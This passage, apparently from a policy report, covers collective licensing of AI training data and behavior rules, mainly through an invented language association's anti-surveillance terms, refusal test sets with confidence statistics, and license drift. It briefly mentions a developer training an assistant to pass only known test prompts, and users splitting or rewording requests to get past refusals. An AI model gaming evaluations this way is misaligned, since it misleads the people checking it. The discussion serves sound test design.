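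The terms on customers are true use rules. Stim makes the service forbid every use that isn't on a list of permitted uses, which rules out even uses that nobody foresaw. A license that listed only forbidden uses would allow those. The association could copy this approach by allowing its speech model to be used only for medical notes, subtitles and archive searches. Surveillance would then be forbidden without any argument over its definition, although the company would still have trouble detecting it.

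The retraining term would be even more useful to the association, because a developer would need its permission for each new version. The association could make that permission depend on how well the current model's ceremonial filter works. A company content to keep selling the old version would not need that permission, so the license for each version should also have an end date.

Payments for output depend on attribution. Stim's preferred provider, Sureel, analyzes a generated song and estimates which licensed works influenced it and by how much. Suppose a service owes €10,000 for a month of generated songs and the society keeps 10% for its costs. A composer credited with 0.5% of the influence would receive €45. If the influence were spread evenly over 20,000 works, each would earn 45 cents. Many composers may therefore care more about the rules on use than about the money. Inaccurate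 attribution would also make the payments unfair, and accuracy is difficult to verify.

Streaming services typically divide a pool of money among the songs people play, so millions of generated tracks could reduce what human musicians earn. The term on royalties addresses this risk, and Stim describes protection against unfair competition from AI output as a central principle of the license. A developer could try to meet the term by paying more, releasing less music or keeping generated tracks off streaming services, but only the last two would change what listeners hear.

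Other societies are adopting parts of the same system. ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026) reports that Canada's SOCAN has approved an attribution company and will test its software for recording opt-in choices. The agreement is with that company, not with a developer of music models, so it doesn't yet bind anyone who trains one.

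### Licenses for text and websites

The UK's Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) has built a store of published text that developers could use for training, fine-tuning, or looking up sources when a model answers a question. CLA's *AI Solution* describes the scheme as voluntary and compatible with publishers' own deals. Publishers could start opting in on March 10, 2026. In *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*, Tobitt (2026) reported early discussions between the agency and AI companies but named no customer. No customer seems to have been announced since.

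Since May 2025, the agency's license for ordinary businesses has let employees paste articles from participating publishers into AI tools, but only tools that don't train on what users enter. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* adds that nobody may use the tools' answers for training either. This use rule binds the office that buys the software, not the company that makes it, but if enough offices need the license, software companies have a commercial reason to offer tools that comply. The association could make a similar agreement with the hospitals that want to use its language.

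Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard that lets a website state its terms in a form that software can read. The nonprofit RSL Collective maintains the standard and also plans to sell AI companies a single license for all its members' content. *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, the collective's written evidence to a House of Lords committee, explains that a website can set different terms for different AI uses, places and types of user, such as schools, businesses and governments.

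A website could therefore allow educational use and exclude governments, which comes close to the association's rule against surveillance, but excluding governments would also exclude nurses in public hospitals. Crowell & Moring's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing* (2025) notes that RSL works largely as a request, like other preference signals. More than 1,500 organizations have announced support. When the Reuters Institute reported on the collective in 2026, its licensing plan was not yet active and members were still reviewing it.

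### Why developers sign

A developer has reason to sign a license when it needs permission to use data and can't easily substitute other data. The UK Government says deals often involve specialist datasets that are hard to replace. Reddit, for example, started requiring authorization from software that collects its pages, and it has signed large licenses with OpenAI and Google.

Negotiating as one body does not guarantee that AI developers will agree to a license. Almost the entire Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster, negotiates through one organization, but the Reuters Institute found that this organization had no agreement with most of the major generative AI companies. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, said that OpenAI and Google did not dispute having trained on Danish articles but would not pay for them. The organization sued OpenAI in February 2026. The German music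 society GEMA also offered developers a license and, according to a British society quoted in the UK Government's report, went to court after they declined it.

Court rulings change how much a license is worth. On July 31, 2026, a Munich court found that the music company Suno had infringed copyright by memorizing and reproducing six songs from GEMA's catalog (Colliander, 2026, *Tysk dom mot AI-musik kan få globala konsekvenser*). *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026) lists one US decision that found training to be fair use, which needs no permission, and another that did not. A developer that can train in a country with looser rules has less reason to accept a collecting society's conditions.

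The EU's highest court may settle part of the question in a case that a Hungarian publisher brought against Google. An adviser to the court gave his view on November 3 in the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026). João Pedro Quintais explains in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) that Szpunar urged the court not to answer the questions about training, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. But Szpunar thought that a chatbot's answers could infringe the publisher's rights if they regularly reproduced its wording so recognizably that readers no longer needed the original. The court doesn't have to follow this advice. If it does, publishers will have more bargaining power over chatbot answers than over training.

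Large owners can also weaken a collective by staying out. The British record industry body BPI told the UK Government that direct deals were "emphatically the best way to create value" and that collective licenses achieved only a fraction of the price. That may be true for an owner with a famous catalog, but when such owners stay out, the songwriters in the collective have fewer works to withhold.

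The twelve composers have little leverage over a speech recognition company, which can cut the songs from the tapes and train on the conversations. They would have much more leverage over the company's planned singing assistant, because few other people write songs in the language. They should therefore exclude singing models from any license for the speech model.

### What lawmakers are considering

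On March 10, 2026, the European Parliament voted 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, for a resolution that supports voluntary collective licenses in each sector. According to the Parliament's summary, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), members want developers to respect an owner's refusal, and they oppose any scheme in which AI companies pay a flat rate for a global license. They also want courts to presume that a developer used protected works if it hasn't met its transparency obligations. That would help a collecting society that suspects a company of using its songs but can't see the training data. The resolution is a request to the European Commission to act and doesn't change the law.

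The Commission has since consulted on copyright and AI. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), the response from the think tank Open Future, argues that licensing can't reach most of the material that developers train on, and proposes a collective payment mechanism instead. Such a mechanism could pay many people who will never get a licensing deal. But if lawmakers replaced permission with payment, creators could no longer refuse to let developers train on their work, and would lose their means of setting rules for how models behave.

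A week after the Parliament's vote, the UK Government reported that it no longer prefers a broad exception with an opt-out, which most respondents to its consultation had rejected. It has not chosen a replacement, and it decided not to intervene in licensing for now. British law allows extended licenses, but no approved scheme was operating. In August the government responded to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a legal duty to disclose training data, by pointing to its planned review of best practice. British societies therefore have to bargain under existing law, often without knowing what a developer has used.

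### Limits on refusing together

Competition law treats most composers as independent businesses. If competing businesses agree not to deal with a customer, that may be an illegal boycott. Regulators generally tolerate collective licensing because it saves customers from negotiating with thousands of owners, but it also gives a collecting society considerable market power.

Under EU law, a collecting society may refuse a license. Axhamn explains that the society must negotiate in good faith, base its terms on objective and non-discriminatory criteria, and give a reason for any refusal. It may depart from its usual terms for a new kind of online service that has been available for less than three years, without having to offer later customers the same terms. This exception would have allowed Stim to experiment with Songfox.

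A dominant society must also avoid abusing its position. In 2008 the EU's highest court considered a complaint by two commercial television channels that Stim charged them differently from the public broadcaster. The court accepted that a society could charge a share of revenue, but held that setting different terms for equivalent services could be an abuse unless the society had a good reason. A European society that wanted to give local companies easier terms, as some African data licenses do, would need such a reason.

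The same logic applies to behavior rules. A society that refuses to license works to any company that builds surveillance products has a reason connected to its members' interests. It would be in much more danger if its members agreed not to supply any developer until the price doubled, or if it exempted a favored company from the surveillance rule. Members should also remain free to license their own works, so that the society is not the only possible seller.

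In the United States, the two largest music societies, ASCAP and BMI, operate under court orders that require them to license public performances to anyone who applies, so they can't impose rules on customers' behavior by threatening to refuse a license. The orders don't cover AI training, but Crowell & Moring also identifies competition law as a risk for RSL's collective license. A new collective should get legal advice before its members agree to jointly refuse licenses.

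### Performers' unions and digital replicas

Unions have more freedom, because labor law lets employees bargain together and strike. In 2023, a strike of almost four months by the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA led to rules on digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or appearance. About 78% of those who voted approved the contract, which also bound the rest.

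The majority vote on the 2023 film and television contract set minimum terms for digital replicas, and each performer could still refuse one. A producer needed the performer's own consent, based on a reasonably specific description of how it would use the replica. If the producer made the replica during a job, it generally had to pay the performer for the days she would otherwise have worked. An actor who needed work might have felt unable to refuse, though, because the contract did not stop a producer from hiring someone more willing. The contract expired on June 30, 2026, so the terms now in force may differ.

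SAG-AFTRA's 2025 video game agreement lets performers suspend their consent, during a strike, to new material made with their replicas. Data bodies usually lack this power. A studio may still have the replica, but it loses the right to make new performances with it. The association could include a similar clause for its singers, suspending permission to produce new synthetic recordings whenever the company breaks the license.

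These contracts bind the studios that employ performers, not every developer that trains a model on films. Music performers have a related problem when record companies license their recordings. Sanganee (2026) reports in *Nordisk kunstnerfront* that Nordic artists' organizations are demanding collective agreements because record and technology companies increasingly make AI deals without consulting performers.

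### Applying the five tests

Stim has a strong mandate for its AI license because it asked rights holders individually. An extended license has a weaker mandate, especially for rules about how a model behaves. The law can authorize a society to collect money for a composer who never joined, and most composers would accept the money. The society can much less safely assume that they share its views on advertising or politics, so rules in an extended license should stay close to interests that nearly all creators have, such as not being impersonated. Publishers and songwriters can also differ on what they consent to. The Council of Music Makers, a British group, told the UK Government that creators' consent should be "explicit, specific and meaningful" and not inferred from old contracts.

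Members of a society can vote at its general meeting, but under EU law, countries may let societies limit voting rights based on a member's earnings or length of membership. A composer with two songs on an archive tape may have little influence over a society that earns most of its money from pop hits. The twelve composers should ask for a separate vote on any license that covers their language.

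Copyright gives owners a claim over copying of their works but not over competition. A human songwriter may write in a popular style and take listeners away from the people who made it popular. Stim's rule on royalties is therefore within the scope of copyright when it protects songwriters from a service built with their work, but it would go too far if it restricted generated music made without their work. A composer can't use her copyright in a song to control a singer's voice, which is why the singers have to sign for themselves.

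Labels on generated music help outsiders and place little burden on them. Restrictions on use burden them more. For example, a student who wants to put a generated song in a documentary has to arrange a separate agreement. That is tolerable while other music services exist, but if one society controlled nearly all the music that developers could train on, it should offer small users a quick and cheap way to get permission.

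Stim's retraining rule gives both sides a regular chance to change the terms, which most licenses don't. But the society negotiates the new license, and a composer who joined for the first version may not want to be in the second. The society should ask her again each time and tell her what the previous version was used for.

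## Writing a group's wishes as rules that can be checked

Stim had lawyers to write its terms, but the association's members start with ordinary sentences. The one they repeat most often is "Our language must not be used to watch us." The company could sign that without promising much, because its lawyers might take "watch" to mean secret police work. The man who proposed the sentence was thinking of a supervisor at a fish-processing plant who wants to know what the workers say on their breaks. The rule is ready to sign only when evidence could settle a dispute over whether someone has broken it.

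To write rules that can be checked, the drafters have to gather the group's wishes, sort them into rules on training, output and use, name who must comply, define a breach, choose a test, set a threshold and provide for amendment. They will probably have to repeat these steps, because a wish that nobody can test has to go back to the people who made it.

### Gathering and sorting the wishes

The most complete existing procedure for the early steps is the social licensing toolkit that the GovLab, an American research center, wrote with the French development agency. A facilitator leads a workshop through questions under six headings: why, what, who, how, when and where. Under "why", participants name activities they want to forbid. Under "when", they decide how long the permission lasts and what should trigger a review. Lawyers then use sample clauses to turn the answers into a draft contract,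 which they bring back to the participants.

One of the toolkit's fictional scenarios shows how easily a wish can be lost in drafting. An aid organization wants data about displaced people living in a settlement. The participants worry about surveillance, so the first draft forbids it. When they see the draft, they ask for limits on any law enforcement or military purpose. The revised clause forbids surveillance and use by "any law enforcement bodies" but doesn't mention the military, and the organization sends it out for signature. The omission is presumably an oversight in the toolkit, but real drafters make the same kind of mistake. The association should show its members every version, including the last, with their own words printed beside each clause.

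Facilitators should also record disagreement, uncertainty and limits that participants will not negotiate, as the GovLab's *A Facilitator's Guide to Establishing a Social License for Data Reuse* recommends. The guide allows for a session to end with a decision not to share the data at all. If a dispute arises in the sixth year, the facilitators' notes may help an arbitrator work out what the members meant by "watch".

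After two workshops, the association might have a list like this:

| What someone said | Kind of rule | First draft |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep the funeral chants out of it" | Training | The company does not train on tapes that the elders have marked |
| "It shouldn't write down a ceremony" | Output | The model returns no transcript of ceremonial speech |
| "Our language must not be used to watch us" | Use, with an output rule to support it | Needs several clauses |
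| "It should respect us" | None yet | Ask for an example |
| "My grandchildren should be able to search the tapes" | None, because it is a benefit | The company provides free archive search |

The request for respect may still lead to a rule. If the woman who made it explains that a map app gets the name of a burial ground wrong, the drafters can write an output rule about place names.

### From "watch us" to a use clause

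A clause about surveillance has to name who must comply and what they must not misuse. The GovLab's sample contract forbids using "the data" for surveillance, discriminatory profiling or law enforcement targeting. It separately defines "derivatives" to include any AI model trained on the data, but the ban doesn't mention them. A company could argue that a police force using the finished model is not using the data. The association's clause should therefore cover the model, its later versions and its transcripts.

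The drafters also have to decide whom to guard against. The rule from the winter meetings named the police, immigration services and employers. At a workshop, a woman describes a husband who secretly recorded his wife's calls to her sister, and none of the three categories covers him. The drafters decide to define the act instead of listing the people who might commit it:

> No customer may use the model, any later version of it or its transcripts to identify, locate or monitor a person without that person's consent. The company must put this term in every customer contract. It must suspend a customer within five working days of receiving credible evidence of a breach.

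"Monitor" needs a definition too. It could mean collecting or searching a person's speech in order to report what she says, whom she talks to or where she goes. Read literally, that definition would stop a journalist from searching a minister's radio speeches, so the clause needs exceptions for things people say to the public and for emergency calls.

The clause creates two duties. A customer breaches the first by spying on someone, and the association may never find out. The company breaches the second by leaving the term out of a contract or failing to suspend a customer in time, which anyone with the contract and two dates can check.

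### A refusal requirement and its test set

Since the speech model can't tell why someone wants a transcript, the company can instead promise to leave out features that mainly help people watch others, such as matching voices across calls or sending an alert when someone says a chosen word. The general assistant that the company plans is different because users tell it what they want, and some of them will reveal a forbidden purpose. The license can therefore add an output rule:

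> The assistant must not help with any part of a task when the request, or the material supplied with it, shows that the user wants to identify, locate or monitor a person without that person's consent.

If a user pastes in forty phone calls and asks which workers mentioned a union, the assistant must refuse. Listing the dates of the calls without naming the workers also breaks the rule, because the supervisor can look up who was on shift. The assistant may summarize a single call when nothing indicates who is asking or why. Someone monitoring workers could exploit this by splitting the job into requests that look harmless, so the use clause is still necessary.

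To check the refusal requirement, the association needs a test set of requests that the assistant should refuse. Members write 300 of them, based on situations they know involving the fish plant, a police station, a border post, a jealous husband or a landlord. Some are in the community's language and others are in the national language, which a police officer may well use. Some are blunt, while others are disguised as workplace safety checks or spread over several messages.

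The members also write 300 similar requests that the assistant should carry out. For example, a nurse asks for a summary of notes she dictated, a daughter looks for her late father's stories in the archive, and a reporter searches the minister's speeches. Without this second set, the company could pass by making the assistant refuse everything. Two fluent speakers judge each answer separately, and a third decides when they disagree.

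The company should see examples of both kinds but not the test itself, or it could train the assistant to refuse those 300 requests and little else. For the same reason, each new version of the model needs new prompts.

### What 300 refusals prove

An assistant that refuses all 300 forbidden requests may still fail on the next one. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and a higher failure rate would make that result even less likely. The test therefore supports a failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence, which means that a model with a rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most about one time in twenty.

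Dividing three by the number of prompts gives nearly the same answer for any reasonably large test with no failures. Sixty prompts without a failure support a failure rate below about 5%, and 3,000 support a rate below about 0.1%.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. Thirty requests reworded ten times each are much closer to 30 tests than to 300, because an assistant that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The best protection is to write a much larger pool of varied requests and draw 300 at random. The result still applies only to prompts like those in the pool. If nobody wrote a request about tracing a debtor, 300 refusals are very little evidence of how the assistant treats debt collectors. The result also doesn't cover users who keep rewording a request until the assistant complies.

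The parties also have to choose a threshold, and 1% may be too high. If people make 20,000 forbidden requests a year, an assistant with a 1% failure rate will help with about 200 of them. However, a rule that allows no failures in the test can reject a good model. An assistant that fails once in a thousand requests has a 26% chance of failing at least once in a 300-request test.

A longer test is fairer to the company. With about 475 prompts and one failure allowed, a pass supports the same 1% limit, but the good assistant now has only an 8% chance of failing the test, so the company might be willing to pay for the extra prompts.

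The license should also limit retests. If the company can take the 300-prompt test ten times and report the best attempt, a model with a 1% failure rate has about a 40% chance of at least one clean result. After a failure, the company should have to change the model or its filters before trying again, and the association should record every attempt.

The limit for wrongful refusals can be looser, because a nurse who is wrongly refused can rephrase her request. Allowing three in 300 would support the claim that the true rate is below about 2.6%.

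### What existing clauses contain

The association could save some work by borrowing a behavioral-use clause, a license term that forbids named uses of a dataset or model. Developers have written such clauses since 2018, often in Responsible AI Licenses. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, studied 308 licenses that people created with an online generator between March 2024 and May 2025. The generator puts ten clauses in every license, and users can add any of fifteen others.

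About half the users in the study customized their choice of clauses. Users most often chose clauses about deception, breaking the law and malicious software, and seldom chose those about activities that risk death or injury. Research-only licenses were the most common type.

McDuff and colleagues also examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Almost 650,000 had a license, and 12.1% of those, roughly 78,000 models, had one with behavioral-use clauses. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports 41,700 such models in January 2024, or 24% of licensed models. Their number had nearly doubled since then, but their share had halved.

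The 2024 study sorted the clauses of seven licenses into 22 types. Several come close to what the association wants. One forbids use in the administration of justice and in "law enforcement, immigration, or asylum processes". Others forbid military surveillance or real-time biometric identification by police in public places. The first would protect a speaker from the police, but it would also stop a court from using the model to transcribe a defendant's testimony in her own language. None of the 22 types directly covers the supervisor at the fish plant, whose victims would have to rely on general clauses about harassment or invasion of privacy.

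Standard wording still has advantages. A software company that combines several models has to follow all their licenses, and if their bans on harassment differ slightly, its lawyers have to work out whether the differences matter. McDuff and colleagues argued in 2024 for "standardized customization", in which licensors pick clauses from a shared library and add only what their own field requires. The association could use the library's voice-cloning clause, which already requires the person's informed consent, and write its own clauses on ceremonies and monitoring.

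The library lacks a way to check compliance. Nearly all of its clauses prohibit something without setting a test or a threshold. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues found that tools for tracking whether users follow the clauses were "severely lacking", and suggested systems for reporting violations and technical methods for tracing models and their output.

### Broad standards and precise lists

Some members would prefer a single sentence requiring every use to be "consistent with our customs". This is short and would cover the husband, the supervisor and people nobody has thought of yet. Te Hiku's Papa Reo license ends with a similar catch-all, but Te Hiku itself interprets it. The association would be giving its tapes to a company, so an employee in the company's support department would probably be the first to interpret "our customs".

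The model might be the next to interpret the sentence. If the company trains it to follow the sentence, it will apply whatever it has picked up about the community's customs, perhaps from a missionary's memoir. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares AI models to judges, because both have to apply general language to situations that its writers did not foresee. In law, a rule's meaning becomes clearer as judges apply it to successive cases and give reasons that later judges can use, but a phrase in a newly signed license has no such history.

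A precise list has the opposite weakness. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought that anyone writing rules for the future faces two handicaps: ignorance of future facts and uncertainty about what the rule should achieve. The husband with the recorder is an example of the first, since nobody had thought of his case. For the second, suppose a hospital wants to search its helpline calls for signs that a caller is suicidal. The members might disagree about whether that counts as watching people or caring for them, and careful wording in the first year would not have settled a question they had never discussed.

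Customers can plan around a list, and the association can test for each item on it. A broad standard closes loopholes, but it gives a lot of power to whoever interprets it. An elder could use it to introduce a rule the group has no right to make, such as a ban on criticizing the council.

The association would do best to use a list for everyday decisions and a narrow standard for new cases. The standard could forbid "other uses that expose a speaker to monitoring comparable to the examples above". A panel of three would apply it, with one member chosen by the speakers, one by the company and a chair acceptable to both. The panel would publish its reasons, and each ruling would apply only to later conduct, so that no customer is penalized for guessing wrong. Each ruling would add a few prompts to the test pool. Over the years, the rulings would build a case history for the vague part of the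 rule.

### When the licensor changes the terms

Some licensors have changed their minds about restricting how their models are used. McDuff and colleagues report that the image generator Stable Diffusion came out under a license with behavioral restrictions, moved to an open-source license and then went back. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under a license without use restrictions.

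Dolma, a collection of text for training models, is the closest case to the association's. Its creators first released it under a license with behavioral restrictions and later switched to one without them. This allowed the OLMo models, which were trained on Dolma, to be released under an ordinary open-source license. A licensor that can remove restrictions so easily gives little security to the people those restrictions protect. The association could guard against this by requiring two member votes, a year apart, before it loosens its rule on surveillance.

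Tightening a rule is harder. One party to a contract normally can't add to the other's duties after both have signed, unless the contract allows it. A company that has spent millions on training won't agree to follow whatever rules the association adopts later. People who received the material under a public license can usually keep using it under the original terms.

The GovLab's sample contract provides for a review at least once a year, but the GovLab acknowledges that it has not fully developed procedures for renewing or revoking a license. The termination clause lets either side end the agreement with, for instance, 60 days' notice, and the company must then return or delete the data and all derivatives. Since derivatives include models, the association could force the company to destroy its product at two months' notice without alleging any breach. Few companies would agree to that,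 though they might accept it as a penalty for a serious breach that they had failed to correct.

A workable compromise would divide the license into parts with different rules for changing them. The main duties would change only when both sides sign. An annex would contain the list of ceremonial opening formulas and the panel's rulings, and the association could update it on its own with 60 days' notice, as long as the changes stay within agreed limits. Any change that requires retraining would wait for the next version of the model, when the company would need new permission anyway under a term like Stim's.

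Everyone also has to know which version of the terms applied on a given day. The generator that McDuff and colleagues studied gives each license a unique identifier and records the template version it came from. The association should number its own terms in the same way.

### When members of the public wrote a model's rules

In 2023 a group of ordinary Americans wrote behavior rules for a chatbot without owning any of its training data. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the experiment, which the AI company Anthropic ran with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. The two organizations recruited a sample of 1,002 adults that matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data.

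The participants used a modified version of Polis, an online tool in which people vote on one another's statements. After casting 30 votes, they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and demands that training could not meet, which left 275 statements. One rejected demand was that the AI report illegal activity, which the chatbot had no way to do.

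To choose among the rest, software divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. A statement's score was the estimated share of the first group that agreed with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the second. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agreed, the score was about 0.77. If everyone in one group but only 70% of the other agreed, it was 0.70. The cutoff was 0.723, so the first statement would be included and the second would not. The researchers chose that number only because it produced 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution that Anthropic already used for its Claude models, which made the two easier to compare.

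Caputo calls this process a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses that objection, since either group could block a statement that the other strongly supported. But a minority too small to form its own group had no such protection, and the smallest minorities would probably have had no members in the sample. If the 6,000 speakers lived in the United States, fewer than one in forty samples of this size would include any of them.

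The researchers then rewrote each statement as an instruction for comparing answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They used constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares pairs of answers according to such principles and its choices guide further training. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

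About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models trained on the two constitutions did about equally well on tests of language and math, and people who chatted with them noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

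These differences suggest that the public's rules had an effect, but the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so some of the gap could be due to chance. They did not measure whether the model followed each rule, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between rules.

Later work has tried to make such rules more specific. *C3AI* (2025) noted the same gap in measurement and cited earlier research in which a few general principles made a model relatively harmless, but specific ones gave finer control over its behavior. This finding supports the association's decision to replace "watch us" with detailed examples. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) combines the public's wishes with expert knowledge, which would suit a community with strong views but no engineers of its own. Other researchers collect people's judgments about particular cases, much as the association's panel would.

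The participants had no contract with Anthropic, so they could not have demanded a correction if the model had ignored half their principles or if Anthropic had never used the constitution again. The association would have a contract, a threshold and a remedy, but only because it has tapes that the company wants. But it has a claim only to rules that protect its own people and knowledge, while the experiment's participants could propose rules for anything the chatbot might say.

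Licenses with behavioral-use clauses have the reverse problem. They create duties, but developers usually choose the clauses, and the people the clauses protect may never see them. The association could write into its license a careful method for finding out what people want, like the one Huang and colleagues used. The company would pay for a vote among the speakers before each new version of the model, and statements that passed would become prompts in the test.

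The association could also define the groups itself instead of leaving that to software. Suppose 95% of other speakers want the assistant to explain the meaning of a ceremony, but only 60% of initiated adults agree. The score would be 0.57, well below the cutoff that Huang and colleagues used, and the assistant would keep refusing.

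## Keeping the rules attached when data becomes a model

The association now has testable rules and a company willing to sign them. But the company plans to license the speech model to a dictation software firm, which will sell its software to a group of hospitals, and a contractor at one hospital may build something else with it. The association has a contract only with the company, so its rule against surveillance binds the contractor only if everyone in between passes it on.

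### Flow-down and share-alike clauses

A flow-down clause requires a licensee to impose the same terms on everyone it passes the material to. The company has to put the surveillance rule into its contract with the dictation firm and require the firm to do the same in its next contract. If each business remembered to include the clause nine times out of ten, the clause would reach the end of a chain of three contracts about 73% of the time. A hospital that never received the clause has broken no promise, so the association could complain only about whoever left it out.

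A share-alike clause in a public license requires anyone who adapts the material and shares the result to use the same license or a compatible one. Copying a protected recording requires permission, which the license grants on conditions, and someone who ignores those conditions may be infringing copyright. The clause can therefore bind people who never signed anything, but only when they do something that copyright controls. NOODL and the research version of Esethu both contain such a clause.

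### The dispute over derived models

A share-alike clause covers a trained model only if the developer needed the license to train it and the model counts as an adaptation of the data. Lawyers disagree about whether either condition is met.

A developer doesn't need this license, or a collecting society's, if a copyright exception already permits the training. US courts have ruled both ways on fair use. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) explains that the arguments depend largely on whether the new product competes with the original and whether training retains copies of it.

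Courts have not agreed on whether a model contains the works it learned from. People who regard a model as derived from its data point out that its weights would be different without the recordings, and that some models can reproduce passages they were trained on. The usual reply is that depending on the recordings is not enough to make a model derived from them. A linguist who learns the language from the association's tapes and writes a grammar also depends on them, but the grammar is not an adaptation of anyone's story. Similarly, a speech recognizer mostly learns which sounds go with which letters, which no storyteller owns. This reply is less convincing for the company's planned singing assistant, which might sing back a recognizable verse.

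A contract can avoid the argument by defining "derivatives" to include models, as the GovLab's sample contract does. A company that signs can't later claim that the license doesn't cover its model. But a stranger who finds the tapes online hasn't agreed to that definition, which is a good reason to give the tapes only to people who sign.

The step from model to application is legally simpler, because the developer builds the model itself into the software. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues describe the law here as more settled, since courts have enforced the conditions of open-source licenses. However, developers drop license terms most often at this step.

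### The license-drift audit

License drift is the loss or change of license obligations as data becomes a model and a model becomes an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured it along this whole chain. They collected the published details of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face, and used the tags on each model's page to link it to its training data. They then searched GitHub, a code-sharing website, for Python files that named any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". Because a name might appear only in a comment, they checked each file for working code that ran the model. This left 136,375 code repositories, which they treated as applications.

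The researchers sorted hundreds of licenses into categories and checked whether the category stayed the same from dataset to model and from model to application. Only 3.9% of share-alike datasets led to a share-alike model, and only 1.7% of share-alike models led to a share-alike application. Machine-learning licenses, the category that includes most use restrictions, carried over to only 0.4% of applications. Permissive licenses, which require little more than credit, replaced most of the restrictive ones.

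Multiplying the two share-alike rates (0.039 × 0.017) gives a rough estimate that share-alike terms are kept through both steps in about 0.07% of chains, or one in 1,500. This assumes the steps are independent, meaning that users are no more likely to keep a share-alike model's license if the model was trained on share-alike data. That may well be wrong, since a developer who respects one license may attract users who respect the next. The second rate also covers only popular models.

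The audit also compared the licenses of datasets directly with those of the applications at the end of the chain. It found conflicts in 25% of 204,307 links between datasets and applications. In nearly two thirds of those conflicts, an application with a permissive license depended on a share-alike dataset.

The audit counted conflicts in 35.5% of links from models to applications, but this figure depends heavily on how one reads the licenses. Jewitt and colleagues found that machine-learning licenses commonly require an application to include the original terms, even if its own code has a different license, and they counted a missing license as a conflict. Only 3.2% of links conflicted under a European Union compatibility table, which wasn't designed for such licenses. The count may also be too strict because many programs fetch the model from Hugging Face when someone runs them, so their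 developers could argue that they never passed it on.

The audit checks only declared licenses, so the 0.4% measures how often the terms remained visible, not how often people obeyed them. A recipe app that dropped a ban on surveillance counts as a failure even though it does no surveillance, and a program for monitoring workers would count as a success if it kept the license file. Wrong tags on Hugging Face would also make the results wrong.

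A developer who never sees a rule is unlikely to follow it, and even terms that are very easy to follow get lost. The 2026 audit by Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues looked at permissive licenses, which require little more than keeping the license text and the copyright notice. The license text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. About 28% of models trained on datasets with complete notices kept those notices, as did fewer than 6% of applications that used models with complete notices.

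Carelessness probably explains much of this. The 2025 audit's software could suggest a compatible license the developer might have used instead for 86% of the conflicts between models and applications. The association can make compliance easier by putting the full license in the same folder as the recordings, with a short notice ready to copy. But on this evidence, it shouldn't expect the surveillance rule to reach the hospital contractor through a public license.

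### Controlling access to the data and the model

The association can also keep control of something that users need. The options differ in what it could still do after the model is in use:

| Arrangement | What the association can still do | What it can't reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public license | Complain about users it can identify | People who remove the license | Finding breaches |
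| Gated download | Refuse new applicants | Copies people already have | Reviewing applications |
| Community-hosted API | Close accounts, change the filter, replace the model | Transcripts that customers have saved | Servers, security and support |
| No public release | Approve or refuse each test | Models trained on other recordings | Few people can use the model |
| Separable model part | Demand its removal | Copies of the part, and the rest of the model | Planning before training, and extra computing |

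A gated download requires each applicant to identify itself and accept the terms before receiving a file. Mozilla Data Collective offers dataset owners this kind of approval, SiliconANGLE reported. A company could require the same approval for a model's weights. In the invented case, the dictation firm and each hospital would sign directly with the association, so the association would no longer depend on the company to pass its terms along. This control fails once someone leaks a copy, so it suits the 380 hours of everyday speech better than the ceremonial tapes, where even one leak would be unacceptable.

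With a community-hosted API, the association would run the model and the company would become a customer or reseller. Te Hiku Media controls its Papa Reo tools this way. A corrected ceremonial filter would take effect for every customer on the same day. Renting one graphics processor all year at an assumed €1 an hour would cost the association €8,760, on top of the €30,000 it already expects to spend on a coordinator and tests. It would also need someone to repair the service at night and on weekends, because hospitals need their notes at all hours.

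Hosting also creates a privacy problem, because nurses would be sending patients' voices to an organization run by the patients' neighbors, in a community that doesn't want anyone to watch it. The association could count requests and delete the audio immediately, or ask a university or public hospital to run the servers while the association kept a contractual right to suspend customers. The terms should also forbid customers from training a competing model on saved transcripts, as Te Hiku's terms do for its transcription website.

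### Withholding models in Brazil

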